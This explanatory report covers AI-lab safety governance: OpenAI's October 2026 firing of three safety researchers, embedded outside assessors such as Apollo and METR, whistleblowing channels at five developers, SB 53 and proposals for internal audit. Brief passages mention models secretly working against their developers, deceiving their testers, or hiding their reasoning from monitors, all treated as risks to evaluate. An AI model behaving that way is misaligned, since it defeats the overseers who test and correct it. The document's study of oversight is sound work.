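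The interviews covered a small sample of ethics staff, who may see obstacles in choices their managers consider reasonable. The interviews cannot show how often companies punish people for raising concerns, but they suggest that ethics staff without formal authority depend heavily on goodwill, which a reorganization can destroy even when nobody intends to weaken the ethics staff.

A second study presented at the same conference, *It's about Power* by Widder and colleagues (2023), covered software engineers more broadly, using 115 survey responses and 21 interviews. It found that even engineers in fairly strong positions often lacked the power to resolve their ethical concerns, partly because they could not risk losing their jobs.

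### OpenAI's disappearing teams

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganized its safety staff. According to The Next Web, the company has dismantled three safety teams: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and, this summer, Preparedness. OpenAI disputes that it dismantled Preparedness. It also disbanded its Mission Alignment team earlier in 2026, which The Next Web doesn't include in its count. That team's former leader, Josh Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist and has reportedly left the company.

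Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left after less than a year. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, citing the Financial Times, reports that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist. It is unclear from her title whether she did an ethics officer's usual work, such as advising staff on when to report a breach. A company with only one ethicist loses the whole function when that person leaves, whatever the job included.

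OpenAI's reason for moving safety work closer to its researchers is reasonable. If a separate team first sees a model near the end of development, colleagues have already made many of the decisions that cause problems. Working beside the developers might also help with the third obstacle in Ali and colleagues' study, because safety researchers would already know the people building the model.

Testers inside product teams still depend on managers whose launches they may delay. A developer could reduce this problem by requiring someone outside those teams to approve a tester's dismissal. OpenAI's reorganizations mainly changed which teams people worked in, rather than who could dismiss them.

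Departures alone are weak evidence that a company has become careless. Tom's Guide notes that no evidence connects the recent exits to a shared disagreement over safety. If a fifth of a company's staff leave every year, a safety team of 25 would be expected to lose five people in a year. Outsiders would need to know the team's size, the turnover on other teams and whether the company refilled the posts.

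Employees' stated reasons for leaving are better evidence than their departures alone. After several safety-minded employees left OpenAI in 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* separated those who had explained their decision from those who hadn't. Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team struggled to get computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly and that he gave up shares to be free to criticize the company.

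That sacrifice also makes it hard to draw conclusions from silence, because some of those who left without comment may have had similar worries but needed the money more. An ombudsman who spoke in confidence with departing employees could notice a pattern that isn't visible in any single resignation. OpenAI seems to have lacked such a channel during the investigation into the board's removal of Sam Altman. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give information to the investigators.

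### Three dismissals in October 2026

Around October 1, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three researchers who worked on safety and alignment. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, traces the dismissals to a search for the source of a leak.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this text for signs of misbehavior. On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI suspected three employees of passing secret design details to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. Security officers asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with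 Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three into meetings at the same hour and fired them.

All three had pressed the company on safety. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. Balesni had proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt and two METR employees spent six days at OpenAI for that investigation, according to beSpacific's repost of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

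| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | Balesni and Korbak heard that it was over their dealings with outside evaluators; Wang heard that it was over an executive's email |
| Did they leak secrets? | They mishandled sensitive information, which the company has not described | They never shared confidential information outside the company |
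| Was using Signal wrong? | The company had not approved it, but this was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
| What about the executive's inbox? | The company had no problem with the access itself | Wang had the access for recruiting, asked for its removal, opened one sensitive email by mistake and told the executive |
| Was it retaliation? | The company has never fired anyone for raising concerns | Korbak believes his warnings about unreadable reasoning were the real reason |

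The two sides agree that the firings were connected partly to the researchers' work with an outside organization that evaluates AI models. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported that OpenAI's first statement linked the violations partly to this work. OpenAI later told NPR that the violations went beyond it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). So the disagreement is largely over whether the outside contacts broke a rule, and what else the researchers did.

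Korbak replied that "talking to METR was my job" in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said that OpenAI had authorized him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. No published evidence contradicts these statements, but OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation.

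Critics suspect that the stated reasons were a pretext. The podcast host Rob Wiblin found them weak, and thought it telling that they differed from person to person although the meetings took place at the same time. A single leak investigation could also produce that pattern, if it found a different violation by each person and ended on one day. Wang says OpenAI cited her use of the inbox, but the company then told the Journal that the access was not the problem, which is harder to explain.

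OpenAI said that it keeps individual employment matters private and that a public back-and-forth would resolve nothing. That is a fair reason not to publish an employee's file, but it does not explain why, according to the three, the company gave them no written reasons. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them directly. In an earlier case, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024 over an alleged leak, could answer the charge because, he said, the company had told him exactly which act was at issue. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he described it as sharing a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

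Protection against removal might not have saved the three researchers' jobs. The German rule for data protection officers still lets an employer dismiss someone for a serious cause, and leaking a valuable trade secret would probably count. But OpenAI would have had to prove the cause if the researchers sued. The Basel Committee's rules for banks would have helped less, because they protect the chief risk officer and none of the three held a comparable post. Nicholas Caputo's proposal for OpenAI comes closer to covering them, because it would protect testers and advisers as well as their chiefs.

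Contact with board members did not protect employees from dismissal either. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, by the researchers' account, they had coordinated with directors and top executives on their outside contacts. Paul Moore, the risk officer at HBOS, had also taken his concerns to the board before he lost his job. Directors can encourage an employee's work without promising to defend the employee, and they may hear of the dismissal only afterward.

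### The letter and the reply

On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's leadership. Its addressees included directors, the board's Safety and Security Committee and the internal Safety Advisory Group, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. In the letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with outside ones.

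OpenAI replied that it agreed with these recommendations. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* points out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, and that only credible signals, such as actions that required a sacrifice, could reassure staff. A more practical request in the letter was for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Such rules would also protect the company, since an employee who broke a written rule could hardly claim not to have known about it.

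Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said he would send OpenAI a demand for transparency, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

The effect on the remaining staff is hard to measure. Korbak said that former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is secondhand, and he is in a dispute with the company. Still, colleagues could become more cautious without knowing who is right, because they saw three people lose their jobs after contact with outside researchers and nobody told them precisely which contacts the company forbids. Wang later said she worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

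### The embedded assessors

Outside assessors are in some ways better protected than employees because they can publish, and OpenAI cannot end their careers by ending their contracts. On September 12, Altman promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access," and on November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations for a first phase.

| Assessor | Task | Notable limit |
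|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results on models used only inside the company |
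| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are the clearest on whom assessors may talk to. OpenAI selects the authorized employees, and Apollo may suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Assessors approached by any other employee must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

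This makes the assessors a poor option for the engineer who knows about the skipped test. Unless the engineer were already on the list, the assessors would have to involve OpenAI before hearing the details, and the company would probably learn who had approached them. An ombudsman would keep the engineer's identity confidential. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak with employees who are not on the list, but this helps only if the assessors already know whom to ask for.

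The assessors also cannot read Slack, the messaging system where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argues that employees help outsiders notice what they have missed. She reads the terms as allowing only two of the four assessors to talk to employees.

In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's employees are to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as the design of its models, whereas OpenAI's employees need approval before they can share. A short list of forbidden topics is easier for a nervous employee to follow than a list of approved people, and it would have met much of the fired researchers' request for clear rules.

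### How disputes over evidence end

thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes how Apollo and OpenAI have agreed to handle disagreements about publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request removals just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

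A stricter rule covers what employees say. Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. For example, if an authorized employee mentioned the skipped test, Apollo could look for the gap in the records, or ask OpenAI to confirm it and report a refusal.

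These terms are better than those evaluators have accepted before. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

Critics object that the scheme falls well short of employee-like access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support much of the magazine's criticism. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

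thezvi makes a more basic objection, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is a compliance officer's work. Apollo might conclude correctly that a model shows no sign of deceiving its developers without ever learning that a team had skipped a required test. thezvi nonetheless welcomes the program, because the assessors are credible and their investigations are valuable.

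In early December, OpenAI and Apollo quarrelled publicly over their arrangement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI was not providing the promised access and had narrowed the evaluation to part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented what was only the initial access. He said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

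Neither man publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the restriction is. Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could reach no conclusion. Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess, which would at least give the directors on OpenAI's safety committee specific points to raise with the company's managers.

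## Who receives an employee's safety complaint at an AI developer

At the large AI developers, internal safety complaints mostly go to compliance officers, lawyers, human resources staff or senior executives. None of the five developers compared below has published a policy that offers employees an ombudsman. OpenAI's embedded assessors must involve the company before discussing a concern with any employee it has not authorized, so most staff there have to use an internal channel or go to a regulator.

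### Five developers compared

The table draws on the companies' own policies, their answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), and the institute's newer *AI Safety Index* (2026). Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published whistleblowing policies that cover AI safety.

| Developer | Who receives a report | Who investigates | Anonymity | If an executive is accused | What reaches the board |
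|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer, unless the employee chooses someone else | Not specified | Outside hotline | A director must be a recipient if the report concerns the officer | Quarterly update |
| OpenAI | Compliance, or a manager, HR or Legal | Compliance and other internal teams | Hotline that allows replies | A check for conflicts of interest, but no separate route | Whatever staff decide to pass on |
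| Google DeepMind | A director, an ethics officer, compliance, legal, HR or an outside party | A whistleblowing team that needs no approval from management | Hotline or similar system | The employee can go to a director | The board or its audit committee shares oversight |
| Meta (planned AI procedure) | A governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk | Not published | Optional | Not published | Not published |
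| xAI (2025) | A manager, HR or the legal department | A team under compliance or legal | Allowed, without specific technical protection | Not published | Not published |

Google's arrangements look the strongest. In 2025 it said that its investigators could hire outside AI experts without management's approval, and that it acknowledged reports within seven days and gave a final outcome within 90. A year later the Future of Life Institute gave it no points for prompt acknowledgment and 2 out of 10 for feedback within three months, without explaining why its scores differed from Google's account. Outsiders can't check which is right because the policies are internal, and Google publishes only its general code of conduct.

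Meta was still writing its procedure for AI risks when it answered the 2026 survey. Under the plan, the chief AI officer would be among the final recipients of employees' complaints. Unless Meta adds an exception, that would include an engineer's complaint that the officer had pressed a team to skip a safety test.

xAI answered the survey in 2025 but not in 2026. Its policy covered only violations of the law, so an engineer who reported a broken company rule might have had no protection under it.

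Neither survey covered Microsoft. The institute names it among large companies that are open about their whistleblowing systems, some of which publish yearly statistics. Longterm Wiki reports that the Microsoft engineer Shane Jones told the Federal Trade Commission that the company's image generator produced images of sexualized violence. Jones alleged that Microsoft's legal team had blocked his attempts to warn the public. Yearly statistics would not settle a dispute like this. If Jones was right, employees have some reason to hesitate before taking safety complaints to a legal department.

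### Reporting the skipped test at OpenAI

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) divides reports into misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns." A report about a skipped safety test could be either, because the policy lists intentional violations of safety policies as misconduct and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern.

If an employee credibly alleges misconduct at OpenAI, an internal team gathers documents and interviews the people involved. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally provides an update within 30 days. The investigator then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. OpenAI's policy does not specify how senior that manager must be or require the manager to work outside the team under investigation.

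If OpenAI treats the report as a safety concern, Compliance reviews it with experts in the subject. They ask whether the right people made the decision and had enough information. That question makes sense for a skipped test, because whoever approved the release did not have the result. But the policy expressly does not count this review as a formal investigation. Compliance may conclude that suitable people were involved in the decision and close the matter, or refer it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

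The engineer could therefore get a stronger process by alleging that the manager skipped the test on purpose, which requires knowing the manager's motive. An engineer who knows only that the result is missing would probably get the weaker process. OpenAI could fix this by formally investigating any report that a required test was not run, whatever the reason.

OpenAI's directors may not hear about reports of misconduct or safety concerns. The company "may" notify the board's Audit Committee of serious misconduct, and Compliance escalates safety concerns "as appropriate." In the 2025 survey, OpenAI said employees could report to a director or a board committee, but the examples of recipients in its current policy include neither.

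OpenAI's hotline protects anonymity fairly well. The company says it cannot see the data that would identify an anonymous reporter, and Compliance can send the reporter questions through the system. As at Anthropic, these protections help little if only one person could have known the reported facts.

### What outside reviewers found

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit based in Germany, compared the publicly disclosed reporting channels at seven developers. Its report, *AI labs' internal channels*, found wide differences in which concerns the channels cover, how they protect people from retaliation, and how independent the reviewers are. Because the comparison relies on what companies publish, a developer with a good private policy would do badly, while a developer could do well with a published policy that it ignored.

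The initiative has looked at OpenAI more closely, with help from lawyers and academics. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new policy at least partly met eight of the initiative's 13 recommendations. One improvement was to give Compliance the central role. The earlier channels ran through the legal team, which Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* identified as a conflict of interest. But AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is of the lawyers and executives. If the head of Compliance reports to the general counsel, the conflict of interest remains, one level higher.

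AIWI discussed its findings with OpenAI, which said it was already revising the policy. When AIWI asked AI developers to publish their policies, another company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

The Future of Life Institute scored nine developers on 29 features of a good whistleblowing system, using international standards and some items specific to AI. Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Alibaba and Mistral each averaged 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0.

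The gaps between the top three are too small to mean much, because some of the scores seem inconsistent with the policies. OpenAI got no points for two-way anonymous reporting, even though its policy describes it. It got full marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, perhaps because of its survey answer about directors, but AIWI found no such channel in the policy. Anthropic got no points for such a channel, although it requires a director to receive complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer.

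A more reliable result is that all nine developers scored zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work. Such measurement would include tracking how long investigations take, how many people suffer retaliation and whether those who report are satisfied. Without these figures, an engineer has to judge a hotline by its written promises and by what happened to colleagues who used it.

### California's SB 53

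California now makes some of these promises mandatory. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires every large frontier developer to have an internal channel for anonymous reports. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million and it has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the developer must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share summaries of reports and responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report.

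That exclusion keeps an accused chief executive from seeing the complaint in the quarterly summary, but it does not require an independent investigator. A compliance officer who works for the chief executive could still handle the case. If the engineer accused only the team that skipped the test, the executive who had approved the release would still receive the summary.

The law's protections depend on who reports and what they report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. If the framework required the skipped test, the engineer could report a violation of the law. The law protects any employee who reports a violation to the authorities on reasonable grounds. The institute thinks all employees can most likely use the anonymous channel to report violations too.

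If the framework did not require the test, the law protects only a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Courts may have to decide whether that covers only a small safety team or also everyone who works on information security. The employee would also need reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk posed a specific and substantial danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The engineer would struggle to show reasonable cause without the test result.

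SB 53 protects neither outside evaluators nor contractors, although AI companies often hire contractors to attack models in search of weaknesses. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of the law. A retaliation lawsuit would worry a large developer more than the fine, because the employee can win damages and, once the employee makes an initial showing, the employer has to prove that it had another reason for what it did.

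OpenAI's policy includes an anonymous channel but no commitment to monthly updates during an investigation or quarterly reports to directors. AIWI notes that the company may provide both in practice. The policy does not limit the channel to covered employees, which goes further than the narrowest reading of the law requires.

Illinois's SB 315 is similar to California's law and has the same requirements for anonymous reporting and monthly updates. It also requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance and publish a summary of the findings (METR, 2026). An auditor could check whether developers sent the monthly updates, while an employee in California can check only for their own case.

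### An engineer who is not sure

All of these channels work best for someone who has already decided to report, but many employees will be less certain. For example, the engineer might have heard that the team dropped the test because another one covered the same danger, and not know whether the rules allow this.

An engineer could report a safety problem on an anonymous hotline, but Compliance would then have a record of it and might question the whole team. The hotline hides the engineer's name but doesn't give them a chance to discuss privately whether to make a formal complaint. An ombudsman could have that conversation with them and keep no permanent record of it.

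The Future of Life Institute gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta full marks for an "Ombudsperson Channel," but it defines this as a reporting channel run by an outside company. Such a company passes reports to the developer, contrary to the ombudsman profession's standards. The institute's 2025 survey listed an ombudsman among the possible recipients of a report, but none of the developers' answers included one.

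A developer that hired an ombudsman would still need the hotline. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a problem to a government authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. A proper ombudsman has none of that authority, so a confidential talk with one would probably not count as a protected report. An engineer who spoke only to the ombudsman would also get no monthly updates, and the directors would see no summary. The ombudsman should explain this at the start, since the engineer might otherwise leave believing they had reported the problem.

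AIWI advises employees with serious concerns to see an independent lawyer before using any internal channel. The lawyer works for the employee and can keep the conversation private, but will not know how the company's tests work. AIWI also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets employees anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The engineer might learn this way whether the other test covered the same danger.

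To support its advice, AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues, which found that people who had reported internally accounted for more than 90 percent of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That share does not show that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator. If most employees go to their employer first, most retaliation cases will involve internal reports even if the risk is the same.

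### The European Union's impartial recipient

The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people than California's law. AIWI's *AI whistleblower recommendations* notes that the directive protects suppliers, shareholders, unpaid advisers and evaluation providers, and that it requires companies with more than 50 employees to have an internal channel. These companies must also choose an impartial person or department to follow up on reports.

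OpenAI meets this requirement in an EU-only appendix that names Compliance as its impartial function. The same team, under the same managers, also handles reports from California, so the label alone does not make it more independent. Under the directive's preamble, the function should be independent and have no conflict of interest, but smaller organizations may assign it to an officer with another job, such as the head of compliance, human resources or legal affairs. EU law therefore allows some of the combined posts that the UN's inspectors want to end.

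The directive still improves the confidentiality employees can expect. In the EU, OpenAI promises in writing not to reveal a reporter's identity beyond authorized staff without the reporter's consent, unless the law requires it. In San Francisco, it makes only a general commitment to share names on a need-to-know basis.

The directive originally protected reports about breaches of certain EU laws. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extended that protection to reports about breaches of the Act, starting in August 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*.

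### Federal bills in the United States

Outside California, and soon a few other states, an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may have little protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. Congress had not passed it when AIWI reviewed OpenAI's policy in January 2026. If the bill is still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

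Congress could also weaken the existing protections by overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. A later bill with a similar ban could cancel SB 53's reporting channel along with the rest of the law, unless it made an exception for whistleblowers or replaced the channel with a federal one.

### What became of the 2024 open letter

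On June 4, 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter on raising concerns at AI companies. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, they asked for an anonymous process that would reach the company's board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism, not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish employees who go public after other routes fail.

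OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, set up that April. The hotline fell well short of the request because its reports went to the company's own staff.

Companies have made the most progress on non-disparagement agreements. AIWI reports that OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses from its contracts and released former employees from theirs, except where the promise was mutual, and that Anthropic made similar changes. Meta has not followed them, and the Future of Life Institute criticized it in 2026 for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

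Employees in some places can now report to regulators anonymously. According to AIWI, the EU's AI Office opened an anonymous channel in November 2025, with its own staff to process reports. California's attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline and can receive reports under SB 53. However, the Institute for Law & AI warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law.

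Employees' safety complaints can now reach the board more easily, but mostly secondhand. Under SB 53, directors should receive quarterly summaries written by company staff. A director who reads that Compliance reviewed and closed a concern about testing may have no reason to ask for the original report. Letting employees send their full reports to an outside director would come closer to the letter's request.

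No developer seems to have offered employees an independent expert body that could receive confidential details with the company's consent. Third Opinion gives employees independent advice, but they must leave out company secrets when they ask for it. OpenAI's embedded assessors come closer, but only for employees on the company's authorized list.

Employees who go public still have weak protection. The institute gave Anthropic and Meta 0 out of 10, OpenAI 5 and Google 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media when other channels fail. OpenAI (2026) still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. That rule is reasonable for the design of a model, but harder to defend if a company applies it to the mere fact that a team released a model without a required safety test.

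## Proposals for an internal audit department at AI developers

An internal audit department would look for skipped safety tests without waiting for a complaint and would report directly to the board. A hotline reveals a skipped test only if somebody reports it, and the directors may then see only a summary written by company staff. Banks and listed companies commonly have internal audit departments. Two papers propose one for frontier AI developers, and the European Union's code of practice for these companies supports a similar approach.

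### The three lines model

Many companies divide risk management according to the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) uses this model to explain where auditors belong.

| Line | Job | Who would do it at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| First | Builds and sells the product, and manages the risks this creates | The engineer's team, its manager and the executives in charge of research and products |
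| Second | Gives expert advice on risk, and monitors and challenges the people who build the product | The compliance officer, the ethics officer and the safety review team |
| Third | Tests whether everyone else is managing risk well, and tells the board | Internal audit |

Some posts span more than one line of defence. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 companies' published safety policies and could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them. The officer approves releases and oversees compliance, so the role probably involves both.

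An ombudsman does not belong in any of the lines, because an ombudsman does not manage risk, monitor it, or assure the board that the company's controls work. Auditors could check that the ombudsman's office has a budget and that employees know the office exists, but they should not read anything about individual visitors.

Even a safety review team that criticizes the company's models severely may be the wrong team to audit them. For example, a team that builds a filter to block questions about biological weapons will have tested it against every trick it could think of. If the same team audits the filter, it will probably try the same tricks and miss the same gaps, and any gap it does find will be its own mistake. European law keeps data protection officers from reviewing their own decisions for much the same reason.

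The people who built a safeguard often understand it best. However, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) warns that auditors who come from a safety team may lack independence when they examine controls they recently helped design. A cooling-off period would let a developer hire such people but temporarily keep them from auditing their own work.

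### Schuett's argument

Non-executive directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they seem to want to hear. Schuett argues that internal audit gives the board a second source of information. A chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the head of audit reports how far to trust that estimate. At an AI developer, the risk officer might report that a model cannot help anyone design a weapon, while the head of audit reports that the test was too easy to support that conclusion.

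He gives several reasons why a developer's tests might mislead its board. The company may never have tested for a particular ability, or laboratory results may not hold in the real world. The people who build a model often run the tests during its training, and they have reason to play down bad results. A model might also deceive its testers. Auditors could question how the company chose its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations.

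Auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety policy. A pause in development is very expensive, so the staff involved have an incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether people are treating the policy as a formality.

His proposal that internal audit also receive whistleblowers' complaints is less convincing. He acknowledges that this is not a typical role for auditors, but thinks employees would trust them more than a department that answers to management. That may be true, and auditors could hear company secrets that an outsider could not. But an auditor, unlike an ombudsman, would have to act on a report of a skipped test, so an engineer would still have nobody to consult off the record. Auditors who handled complaints would also be badly placed to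 judge how well the company handles them.

Schuett sets out three limitations of his own:

- **Friction.** OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods, which could have added weeks or months.
- **Capture.** Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper.
- **People.** The department is only as good as its auditors' ability and willingness to find problems, and few candidates know both auditing and AI.

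He responds to the concern about friction by arguing that haste can also be costly. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors were reacting to a public embarrassment, and they would not punish a skipped test for weapons risks they never heard about. He recommends using outside auditors alongside internal audit to counter capture. A developer could also adopt the Basel Committee's rule that a bank should publicly disclose the removal of its head of internal audit.

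The evidence for internal audit comes from other industries, where studies cited by Schuett link it to better financial performance, stronger controls and less fraud. As with the bank studies of risk officers, these links may arise because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Schuett found no frontier AI developer that seemed to have an internal audit department, so nobody could study its effects there.

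### Choices in setting up the department

Gomez and colleagues address two questions Schuett left open, which are how a developer should build the department and what it would do from day to day.

**Mandate.** The head of audit proposes a plan, usually for the next 12 months, that lists what the auditors will examine and why. The board or one of its committees approves it. If the chief executive could remove items from the plan, management could prevent audits of anything it did not want examined.

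Auditors can examine the models, the systems around them, or the decisions people make about them. Examining a model, for example by attacking its filters, gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is the most expensive kind of audit. Its findings also go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing new attacks. Auditing systems includes checking protection against theft, activity logs and incident response. Auditing decisions means checking whether the right people approved a release with the right information. This is the cheapest kind of audit, and its findings last longest. None of the three is enough alone, because a release can get every required approval even if its filter does not work.

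**Staffing.** Employees know the company and can work inside its security perimeter, but outsiders may suspect them of judging their employer too leniently. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but the company must share confidential information with it, and the firm has a conflict of interest if it also sells the company consulting. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible option is a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists as needed. A company can also change its approach over time, as the British bank Monzo did. It began with a fully outsourced department in 2018, moved to a mix of internal and outside staff, and had a largely internal department by 2024.

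Companies typically audit their riskiest areas once a year. That may be too infrequent for an AI developer, but every audit takes up the time of the safety staff who answer the auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping yearly audits for governance and other stable areas, examining the fastest-changing risks more often, and adding reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens.

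Under professional standards, auditors should have access to whatever they need. At an AI developer, this could include a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief could use the weights to run the model without any safeguards.

| Information | Examples | What auditors would struggle to judge without it | Harm if it leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organization charts, board minutes | Who was responsible for a decision | Low |
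| Procedural | Test methods, system documentation | Whether a safeguard is well designed | Moderate |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedure | Moderate to high |
| Technical | Model weights, logs, raw test results | Whether a test or safeguard works | Highest |

A developer can reduce the danger of giving auditors access. Auditors who review policies do not need the weights, and those who do need them can work in a computer environment that records their activity and lets no data out. OpenAI gave Apollo Research access to the hidden reasoning of two models for a limited period and at a limited rate. If a company still withholds something important, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the gap affects their conclusions.

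**Reporting.** Auditors send their findings to management, so it can fix the problems, and to the board, so it can check whether management did. If the board has a safety committee, as OpenAI's does, that committee would probably understand a finding about weapons tests better than an audit committee used to financial accounts.

### Auditing the skipped test

If the board approves an audit of whether the developer ran every required test before release, the auditors first list the tests that the safety policy required for each model, using the version in force on the release date. Otherwise a manager could defend a missing test by pointing to a rule the company loosened after the release.

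The auditors then look at how the release process is supposed to work. If a manager only has to tick a box marked "tests complete," the design is weak even if every manager has been honest. A better process would require a link to the raw results.

Next, the auditors trace every result in each model's safety report back to the original logs, noting the date and who ran the test. They also confirm that the company released the same version the testers examined, since a developer could run every test faithfully and then change the model. Gomez and colleagues include this check among their examples.

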